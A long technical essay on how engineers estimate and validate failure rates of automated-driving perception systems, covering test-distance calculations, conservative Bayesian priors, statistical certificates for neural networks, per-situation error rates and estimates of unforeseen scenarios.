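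The upper bound is therefore the better figure when a manufacturer has to show a regulator that the car meets a limit. However, upper bounds are awkward to add. If engineers calculate separate 95% bounds for ten scenarios, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so they can guarantee only 50% confidence in the sum. The sum will also usually be far too pessimistic, because the true rates are unlikely to be near their bounds in all ten scenarios. A workable compromise is to divide the budget using means and require an upper bound for the total, or for the few scenarios that contribute most to it.

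### Why test drives are not enough

If a car encounters one blocked lane every 50 hours, 6 million encounters would take 300 million hours of driving. If engineers staged one encounter every five minutes on a test track, day and night, they would need 57 years. Werling and colleagues use "approval trap" to mean building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it.

The best-known calculation of this kind starts from the rate at which American drivers caused deaths in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than theirs. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Showing that the car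 is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

Fleets have grown since then. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*. But collecting evidence this way means putting the cars on public roads first. Estimating the rate of more frequent outcomes also takes much less driving. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, about 50 million driverless miles were enough to find 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers.

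### How engineers set and shorten a test distance

In ISO 21448, a "validation target" is a value that engineers can test against to argue that a system meets its risk acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a paper from June 2025, derives one for automatic emergency braking, following an example in the standard. In the example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers travel M kilometres in a year and cause A such collisions, the accepted rate is A/M per kilometre, or less if the manufacturer adds a safety factor.

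The engineers then assume that needless braking occurs at a constant average rate and that one event does not make another more likely. Under these assumptions, the number of events over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. They choose a distance so long that a car exactly at the accepted rate would have only a small probability α of completing it without an event:

test distance = −ln(α) ÷ accepted rate

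At an invented rate of one rear-end collision per million kilometres and with α = 0.05, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without braking needlessly even once.

If the car brakes needlessly, it has failed the test, and the engineers may not simply keep driving until the record looks better. Suppose it brakes needlessly once in the first 3 million kilometres and they extend the test to 4.7 million, a distance that would have allowed one event if they had planned it from the start. A car whose error rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with either no events in the first 3 million kilometres or one event in 4.7 million, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because engineers decide in advance when they may stop for each possible number of events. These tests save effort mainly when some events occur, since engineers would otherwise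 have to start again after each failure.

Starting again after a repair also has a weakness, because it gives a car more chances to pass by luck. If the repairs achieve nothing, a car at the limit that gets ten fresh attempts has a 40% chance of passing at least one. In 1997, Littlewood and Wright proposed a more cautious rule, which keeps the old record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, revisit their example, in which software must have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, reaching that probability takes 4,602 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, the total rises to 9,229.

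The easiest way to shorten the test is to require less confidence. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 63% divides the test distance by 4.6. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. The June 2025 paper gives the level in the standard's example as 67%, but the paper's factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%. At 63% confidence, a car exactly at the limit would pass the test more than a third of the time.

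Another shortcut is to change the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero than a uniform prior does. In the invented example, it cuts the distance from 3 million to about 1.9 million kilometres without making the car any safer. The paper recommends keeping the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

Other reductions in test distance use real information. If only one needless braking in ten causes a collision, the accepted rate of needless braking is ten times higher and 300,000 kilometres are enough. But the one in ten is an estimate, and the calculation leaves out its uncertainty. Engineers can also count a more frequent event that comes before needless braking, such as a false prediction of a collision, and multiply its rate by the probability that the car then brakes. They often have to take this probability from an older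 version of the system, which may behave differently.

Extreme value analysis is a statistical method that estimates the collision rate from how close the near misses were. In studies of ordinary driving, its estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less data than counting collisions, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Replaying recorded drives through new software also reduces the distance that must be driven, as long as the sensors and their positions stay the same. The paper finds gaps or serious shortcomings in every method it reviews, and concludes that none can fully replace test drives.

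### Starting from a belief that engineers can defend

A uniform prior poorly describes what engineers know. Before any tests, it gives a detector only a one-in-two-million chance of meeting the limit of 5×10⁻⁷, even if a competent team has spent years designing it. A more favourable prior may be closer to the truth, but nobody can justify its exact shape. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it unrealistic to expect anyone to know the complete distribution. When tests produce few or no errors, the details of the prior can determine the estimated error rate.

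Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the part of their belief that they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this value". Many priors are compatible with that statement, and the engineers use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the American road death rate of 1.09×10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose a company is 90% sure, before any road tests, that it has met its design goal of making its car 100 times safer than human drivers. It wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at the design goal, the worst rate that still counts as success. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car is unacceptable but hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one.

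The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely for a good car than for a bad one, and multiplies the odds by about 1 + 1.08×10⁻⁸. The company therefore reaches its target after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. If it is only 10% sure at the start that the car is good, it needs 476 million miles.

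For the blocked lane, the same method with a 90% belief in a failure rate of 5×10⁻⁹ reduces the test from 6 million encounters to 1.5 million, which still takes 75 million hours of driving.

A single failure can undo the advantage of this prior belief. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has the same 90% belief, sees one death during testing and wants to support a stricter limit of 4.12×10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. It needs 3.9 billion miles of testing, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The least favourable prior now places the 90% probability on an almost perfect car, because such a car would be very unlikely to cause the observed death.

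Salako and Muhammad show that an ordinary prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing required through assumptions that go unnoticed. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of error rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches these probabilities, the number of tasks required rises from 4,602 in the earlier example to 46,861. The uniform prior's other details, which nobody had defended, had therefore cut the required testing by nine-tenths.

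Engineers also have to repeat the search for the worst prior whenever they ask a different question. The least favourable prior for an upper bound differs from the one for a mean, and Zhao and colleagues warn that swapping them makes the result too optimistic.

The main objection is that someone has to justify the partial belief. In the blocked-lane example, a team that was 90% sure would need 1.5 million encounters, while a team that was 95% sure would need none, because it would already have the confidence it wanted. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a very long test by claiming slightly more confidence at the start. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial belief strongly influences the result at very high levels of reliability, and that engineers need to identify when they can justify it.

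Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from a simple safety mechanism that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a mechanism by conventional methods and look up how often similarly verified mechanisms later proved faulty. This evidence is a sound basis where it exists, but it does not cover a learned detector that must first recognise the danger. For such a detector, I expect a regulator would give a figure like 90% little weight unless similar predictions had proved accurate for earlier detectors developed and checked in the same way.

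A retrained version of the car needs further testing. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the company is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version still needs 19 million test miles. If the company is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the company no longer has a direct belief that the new version meets the design goal.

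### A proposed certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that a regulator could check without seeing inside the network. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies of each, and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the developer can calculate how often a disturbance would make the network choose a wrong answer. The developer averages this rate over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

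Tests give some evidence that the underlying method works. Researchers tried it on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which are small enough to count the failures exactly. The estimates were within 1% of the exact results and took less than 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and it did not finish within a day on slightly larger networks. In two tests of a language model on text with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores were not normally distributed.

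Levy and Perl go much further when they apply the method to emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹. To calculate the margin they use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any set of independent scores between 0 and 1. For a margin t and an error probability α, it requires:

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

Levy and Perl point out that developers can use the inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but the paper does not give the result. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3×10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images per second. Even then, the estimated failure rate would have to be zero, because the margin is equal to the limit.

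If no errors occur, an exact test needs about 4.6×10⁹ trials for the same limit and confidence, 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more because it allows for scores that vary as widely as coin tosses. Its margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough.

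The small-network results cannot make up for missing samples, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a probability of 10⁻⁹. The assumption of a normal distribution is also hard to check where it matters, since a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to values about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand scores can look normal yet provide almost no information about values that far out.

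The method starts with images the network already classifies correctly, and a larger sample would not fix this. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in undisturbed images could still get an excellent score, because the calculation excludes those pedestrians. The method measures robustness, meaning how well correct answers withstand small disturbances. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) aims to estimate something closer to what a safety case needs, the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from actual use. It combines robustness with information about how often different inputs occur.

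The units also differ, because Levy and Perl set their limit per hour of operation but the method gives a failure probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 in an hour. If each image were a separate chance of disaster, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. In practice, one missed image may be harmless and a long run deadly, so the conversion requires a model of how long errors last and what the car does in the meantime. Levy and Perl weight each type of disturbance by how often it occurs, but this does not convert a probability per image into one per hour.

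Their braking example is a proof of concept without measured results, and they say a full validation would need a real system. They also warn that random samples may miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly. The first stage of the proposal is more convincing than the second because it fixes the limit before the tests, and an authority could do that with any statistical method.

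### Independence, representative data and correct labels

All these calculations depend on assumptions about the data, and a larger test does not correct them when they are wrong.

Independence often fails because test data comes in clusters. If a camera records 100 nearly identical images of each pedestrian, 6 million images show only 60,000 encounters. An error-free result then supports an upper bound of about 5×10⁻⁵ per encounter, a hundred times the limit for the blocked lane. Engineers should count encounters instead of images. Even encounters may be related if they come from the same street on the same foggy evening. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative estimates.

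The test data must also resemble actual use. Suppose a test leaves out a type of encounter that makes up 1% of the total, and the car fails in one out of a thousand of these. These failures alone add 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability, which is 20 times the limit, and the test cannot detect them. To reduce this risk, Werling and colleagues randomly draw the speeds and positions for their test-track encounters from a distribution based on customer data.

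Test data can stop being representative if developers see it too often. When they repeatedly adjust a network after looking at its results on the same images, the network gradually becomes better at those images than at new ones. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting the development team's access to it.

Finally, estimating the error rate requires knowing the right answer in every trial. If labellers overlook half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the test records only half of the detector's errors, and the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. Labellers and the detector are most likely to both miss a pedestrian who is hard for people and cameras to see. For disturbed images, Dong and colleagues assume that an image very close to a labelled one has the same label, which is reasonable only if the distance is small enough.

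A wrong label can also make a correct detection count as an error. A team that hopes for an error-free test will examine every apparent error and remove those caused by bad labels. If it does not examine the apparent successes with the same care, every correction lowers the estimated error rate.

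## How known operating conditions change the error rate

A test gives the right overall error rate only if it contains each kind of weather as often as the car will meet it. Engineers can avoid depending on the mix in the test data by estimating a separate error rate for each situation, meaning each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

overall error rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × error rate in that situation)

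Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog. If 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, it misses 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149% overall. If 5% appear in fog, it misses 0.345%, more than twice as many, even though the model is the same. About a third of the misses happen in fog in the first case, and nearly three quarters in the second.

A car can meet an average limit on failures and still fail much more often in some conditions. The car in the traffic jam is allowed to fail in one of every two million encounters with a partly blocked lane. If 1% of these encounters happened in fog and the car never failed in clear weather, it could fail in one of every 20,000 foggy encounters and still meet the limit. In fog, the people in the other vehicle would then face a hundred times the permitted average risk.

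A language model's error rate can depend on the mix of questions a user asks. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would get about 84% right for a user whose questions are 80% of the easier kind, and about 62% for a user with the opposite mix. Both mixes are invented, as were those in the original comparison. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which made that comparison, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less sensitive to the mix.

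### Estimating how often each situation occurs

The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions a car may drive in. An operational profile adds how often each of them occurs in actual use. Engineers can estimate this profile from weather records, traffic counts or fleet logs. Weather records include foggy hours when nobody is driving, and traffic counts include vehicles without the system. Fleet logs reflect actual use most closely, but they exist only once similar cars are on the road, and they may lack details nobody thought to record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that engineers should carry the uncertainty from these limitations into their reliability claims, and extends conservative Bayesian inference to do this.

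Even a good log is only a sample. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a lower and an upper estimate for the share of each situation. If m of M logged cases belong to the situation, the estimates are:

lower share = m ÷ (M + s)

upper share = (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

The number s works like a count of imaginary extra cases added to the data. The lower estimate assumes that none of them occur in the situation, and the upper estimate assumes that all of them do. With s = 2 and 4 foggy encounters out of 200, the share of foggy encounters lies between 2.0% and 3.0%, and the overall error rate in the example lies between 0.20% and 0.25%.

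This range is too narrow to serve as a safety margin because it reflects only the choice of prior. Another 200 encounters might include only one in fog or as many as eight. If the encounters are independent, an exact 95% upper bound on the share in fog is about 4.5%, which gives an error rate of 0.32%.

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) treats both the share of miles driven in each condition and the accident rate in each condition as uncertain. In an invented example, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident, yet the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per thousand miles. The estimated accident rate falls within every condition, but the cars drive more than expected in the most dangerous of the five. The initial assumption was that they would do 10% of their miles there. They did 127 of their 500, which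 raises the estimated share to about 23%. An assessor who pooled all the miles would have lowered the estimated accident rate, because all 500 were free of accidents.

Popov's conclusion holds if the 500 miles were driven in ordinary use. If the company had sent its cars into bad conditions on purpose, the miles would still be evidence about accident rates in those conditions, but not about how often customers drive in them.

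The fleet's average accident rate may also not match the rate of any one car. One of the five cars drove 7 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, and another drove 45. With the updated accident rates, a car that always drove like the first would have 1.8 accidents per thousand miles, and one that always drove like the second would have 3.2.

### How finely to divide the conditions

The weighted average works best if the error rate is nearly constant within each situation. "Fog" covers both thin mist and fog so thick that the car can see only 20 metres, so a region with thicker fog will have a higher error rate in "fog". Engineers can divide the conditions further, but the number of situations grows quickly. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes each situation by a list of yes-or-no facts about the environment. Three facts, such as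 rain, wind and darkness, give 8 situations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. With twenty facts, the 6 million error-free encounters needed for the blocked lane would average fewer than six per situation.

Dividing the data can also make a detector look worse without any new evidence. Suppose it handles 1,000 encounters without an error. The earlier formula, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives an expected error rate of 1/1002, or about 0.1%. If engineers split the same encounters equally among ten situations, the expected error rate in each is 1/102, so the average is about 1%. The estimate rises because each situation has its own uniform prior, which acts like one imaginary error, so the split increases the number of imaginary errors from one to ten.

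One remedy is to estimate the error rate in one situation partly from results in others. Tunctürk and colleagues did this with three language models that read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. No model made an error on pages with a single hazard statement, in 18 to 20 runs each. The upper estimates of their error rates on these pages were still 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, because the estimates also used results from pages with several statements, where the models had failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. Poor results on those pages made the estimates more cautious. But this method can also make estimates too optimistic. For example, good results in clear weather may make a detector look better in fog than the few foggy cases justify.

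The same experiment shows that the number of tests in each situation can be misleading. Each model processed nine substances ten times each. The upper estimate for the best model was 3.6% when Tunctürk and colleagues counted every run as independent, but 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

Dong and colleagues' 2021 reliability model takes the division much further. They split the space of all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell, and test random inputs from the cell to see how often the network gets them wrong. Multiplying the two and adding up over all cells gives the overall error rate. If q is a cell's share and λ its error rate, the variance of the total is:

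sum over all cells of [λ² × Var(q) + q² × Var(λ) + Var(q) × Var(λ)]

This formula includes uncertainty about both the environment and the network, provided that all the estimates are independent.

On an artificial problem with 62,500 cells, the weighted error rate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% if every cell counted equally, so the network evidently made more of its errors where inputs were common. However, its error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, and on another artificial data set the method gave 0.83% where the test error was 8%. A likely reason for these low estimates is that many cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct label. Dong and colleagues label these cells by a majority vote among the network's own predictions. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts its predictions as correct.

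Images are harder still, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a small set of features, estimate the shares in that feature space, and test only a sample of the regions. They also assume that the data reflects actual use, but acknowledge that developers often deliberately balance training data so that rare categories are well represented.

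### When conditions depend on each other

Engineers who put new shares into the weighted average assume that the error rate within each situation stays the same. This assumption can fail when a condition they left out also changes. If most of the fog in the test data occurred at night, the 5% error rate describes fog at night and may be wrong for a region with foggy mornings. Engineers need some idea of what causes the errors to divide the situations usefully.

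*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how a correlation can mislead engineers. In the example, the weather affects both the brightness of an object and the detector's performance. The detector does better on bright objects only because objects tend to be brighter in favourable weather. In any given mix of weather, high brightness makes detection worse. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the camera images would raise the rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

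A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data. They compare such a network with a fault tree, which treats its basic causes as independent. But in traffic, other vehicles are more likely to hide an object when the road is crowded or the object is small. When the network includes these links, the overall failure probability is about 30% more sensitive to hidden objects than in the fault tree. This figure also comes from made-up data for a realistic design.

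In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose using causal models more widely. Their models combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a machine-checkable description of the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. They illustrate the approach with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving. Zou (2026) explains the motivation in an article for the University of York, *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer often needs to know what will happen if visibility gets worse. A causal model can answer that only if its causal links are right, and driving data alone often can't show that a link is missing.

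### Testing risky conditions first

If fog makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 1,000 encounters contains only about ten in fog. Engineers can test more foggy encounters than that, as long as they choose them at random and weight the result by the true share of fog. In the example with error rates of 0.1% and 5%, running about 6.5% of a fixed number of tests in fog would give the most precise estimate of the overall error rate.

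Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol for choosing what to examine first. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a slice is a part of the data with something in common, such as night scenes. A language model suggests slices that people might overlook, and engineers review the list. Each slice gets a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability

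Severity is how bad a missed hazard could be, exposure is how plausible the condition is, and detectability is how easy the detector's task is. Overreliance is the danger that good average results make people trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and engineers examine the highest-scoring images.

Hüger, of the automotive software company CARIAD, tried this on 1,000 street images, selecting 200 of them. Of the images selected by risk, 98.5% showed a missed pedestrian in a risky slice, compared with 34.0% of a random selection. Most of this improvement comes from how success was measured. An image counted only if it belonged to a risky slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images had a risk score of zero, so a random selection would have reached only about 37% on average even if the detector had missed somebody in every image.

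The software tagged images for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles using the output of the same detector that was under test, so an image in which the detector detected nobody could not get any of these tags, even if the street was full of people. Hüger warns that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses and that the results are not unbiased error rates. The selection also takes images with several hazards first, so it isn't random even within a slice.

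The most useful part of the protocol is its reporting rule, which has engineers publish the measured result for each slice and state where the evidence is limited. The 1,000 images included only two at night and three with glare. The risk-based selection picked both night images and none with glare. These are far too few to support a claim about either condition, however well the detector does overall.

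### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD and uses estimates that engineers can update from field data. The data could come from a detector in "shadow mode", which processes real camera images but does not control the car. Each component has a contract for each situation. The contract's assumptions describe which conditions the component is probably in, and its guarantee describes how likely the component is to behave safely there.

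Herd and colleagues express both parts in subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps lack of evidence visible. An opinion about a yes-or-no statement, such as "the detector finds the pedestrian", consists of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. After r successes and f failures:

b = r ÷ (r + f + W)

d = f ÷ (r + f + W)

u = W ÷ (r + f + W)

expected probability = b + a × u

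Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The base rate, here 0.5, is the probability assumed before there is any evidence, and W, here 2, is the weight of that assumption. In the test data, the detector met one truck in fog at night and missed it. Belief is therefore 0, disbelief is 1/3 and uncertainty is 2/3, so the expected probability of finding such a truck is 1/3.

Every such opinion is equivalent to a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters r + aW and f + (1 − a)W. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, this is the distribution that Bayesian updating gives from a uniform prior. For a single situation, subjective logic therefore gives the same answer as the earlier formula in a different notation, which other researchers use to express doubts about safety arguments. For conditions with more than two values, such as clear, rain and snow, the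 equivalent is a Dirichlet distribution, which Popov also uses for the operational profile.

Herd and colleagues multiply the opinions about each condition to get an opinion about the whole situation. This requires the conditions to be independent, but weather and time of day often aren't. If there is fog 2% of the time and dawn or dusk makes up 10% of the time, multiplication gives a share of 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk. If half of all fog occurs at those times, the true share is 1%.

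When the car is unsure which situation it is in, Herd and colleagues divide each result among the possible situations. If the car is 80% sure that the weather is clear and 20% sure that it is foggy, a failure adds 0.8 failures to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. This simple method ignores the evidence that the failure itself gives about the weather. If the error rate is 0.1% in clear weather and 5% in fog, the failure has a 93% probability of having happened in fog. Assigning only 20% of it to fog makes fog look safer than it is.

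Finally, a subjective-logic operation called deduction combines the guarantees for each situation into one opinion about the component, weighting each guarantee by the situation's estimated share.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions are true and the situation is always known. They then tested an object detector on a public set of driving images. Its recall, the proportion of pedestrians it found, differed greatly between situations:

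| Situation | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

Only 22 of the 24,650 pedestrians appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the detector's poor recall on them barely affects the pooled recall. With so few cases, the choice of prior affects the estimate. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall from 0.217 to 0.283. If the 22 results are independent, the equivalent Beta distribution gives a 95% probability that the true recall is between about 0.10 and 0.44, well below the pooled recall. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting the detector's use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

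When Herd and colleagues combined all the situations, the expected recall was again 0.653, but its variance was 21.4 times that of the pooled estimate. This widened the 95% margin from 0.6 to about 2.8 percentage points. They attribute the increase to situations with little data and to uncertainty about each situation's share, and they regard the pooled estimate as overconfident.

Much of the increase probably comes from the arithmetic of subjective logic. The uncertainty for each situation is about 2 divided by its number of pedestrians. Multiplying this by the situation's share of all pedestrians gives about 2 divided by the total number of pedestrians, which equals the pooled uncertainty. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, so an average weighted by share would have about 15 times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector performed equally well in all of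 them. When the shares and the error rates come from the same images, an ordinary probability calculation gives nearly the same margin with or without the division into situations.

The separate estimates are more valuable when the share of each condition comes from a source other than the test data, because the pooled estimate cannot be adjusted for the new shares. If 5% of pedestrians appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, instead of the 0.09% in the test data, expected recall would fall from 0.653 to 0.633.

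Wrong labels easily distort small records. If 1% of the clear daytime cases were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall in those foggy conditions would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty given by Herd and colleagues' formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the record would seem to contain more evidence, although they report that such mistakes increase uncertainty.

The calculation also treats every pedestrian as an independent trial, although the 24,650 pedestrians came from at most 10,000 images. If the 22 pedestrians in fog came from three or four images, the range of 0.10 to 0.44 is much too narrow.

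Recall per pedestrian also does not measure risk. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a nearby, fully visible person is more serious than missing a distant, mostly hidden one, but both count as one failure. A moving car normally captures many images of the same person, so a recall of 0.653 does not mean that it overlooks a third of the people in its path. The estimate also excludes any conditions missing from the list of situations.

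Herd and colleagues tested only one component. They suggest that a detector's guarantee could become an assumption in the contract for the software that plans the car's movements, but they leave this for future work. The planner needs information about how long a pedestrian will go undetected, which a single figure for recall in fog does not provide.

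## Conditions that were not foreseen or have changed

Separate error rates for fog, rain and darkness do not help when a car meets something the engineers did not foresee, such as a mattress on the motorway if they listed only vehicles, people and animals as obstacles. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that automated vehicles will meet conditions nobody has tested them against even in simple environments, and considerably more often in city traffic.

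A mattress on the road is an unlisted condition inside the operational design domain (ODD). The car is on the kind of road it was built for, in the right weather, but has no test results for what lies ahead. A car can also end up outside its ODD, for example when one that should not drive in rain fails to notice a shower. Its designers knew about rain but never meant the car to handle it. The environment can also change while the car stays inside its ODD. As new kinds of vehicle appear and lane markings wear off, old test results gradually become less accurate. Werling and colleagues add that the spread of automated cars may change how often hazard scenarios occur.

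*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for the incompleteness of a model, as distinct from randomness and from uncertainty about the model's parameters. More driving in fog improves the estimate for fog, but a table with no row for mattresses gives them a probability of zero, however much data goes into the other rows. Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, recommend restricting the operational design domain (ODD), observing cars in the field, combining components with different weaknesses, and estimating how much uncertainty remains.

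### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Each of the four combinations calls for different work:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenario | Check again after changes to the car | Change the design or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
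| Unknown scenario | Nothing to repair, but no evidence of safety either | Find the scenario, or estimate how much risk such scenarios add |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car as well as the road. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the "triggering condition", which exposes a weakness in the system's recognition. A retrained network might recognise that sign but misread another, so a scenario that was safe can become hazardous without any change to the road.

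Engineers can test the sensors, the planning software and the whole car against known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, the standard recommends methods such as exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Once a hazardous scenario is discovered, it is reclassified as known, and after a successful repair it is reclassified as safe.

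Estimating how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered is much harder. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, note that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the number of hazardous scenarios or how often they occur. Putze and colleagues proposed a sum over chains from trigger to harm, but it covers only the chains that engineers have identified. A complete risk estimate needs another term for the rest.

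A simulator can help with part of the search by varying a pedestrian's speed, the traffic and the light until it finds a dangerous combination that nobody had considered. It cannot include an object, such as a mattress on the road, unless somebody has added that object to its library. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that meet the standard's requirements.

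Real driving is the remaining option, but there is little agreement on how much is enough. The 2025 paper on residual risk quotes a draft of another ISO document, according to which about as much test driving is appropriate for Level 3 cars as for current Level 2 systems. That much driving is affordable, but a Level 2 system has a driver watching the road, so the same test distance leaves more risk uncovered at Level 3. The second edition of ISO 21448 had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

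### The Good–Turing estimate

A fleet's log contains some evidence about what the fleet has not yet met. If nearly every unusual object in the log appears many times, the cars have probably met most of the common ones. If many appear only once, there are likely to be more that the cars have missed. Good and Turing turned this idea into a formula while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts:

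chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ number of types observed exactly once ÷ number of observations

The number of types seen only once in the log, divided by the total number of observations, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen type. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this probability the "missing mass". If one observation is removed from the log at random, its type will be missing from the rest only if it was the sole example. The fraction is therefore the share of observations that would have been new, and the next observation is in almost the same position as the one removed.

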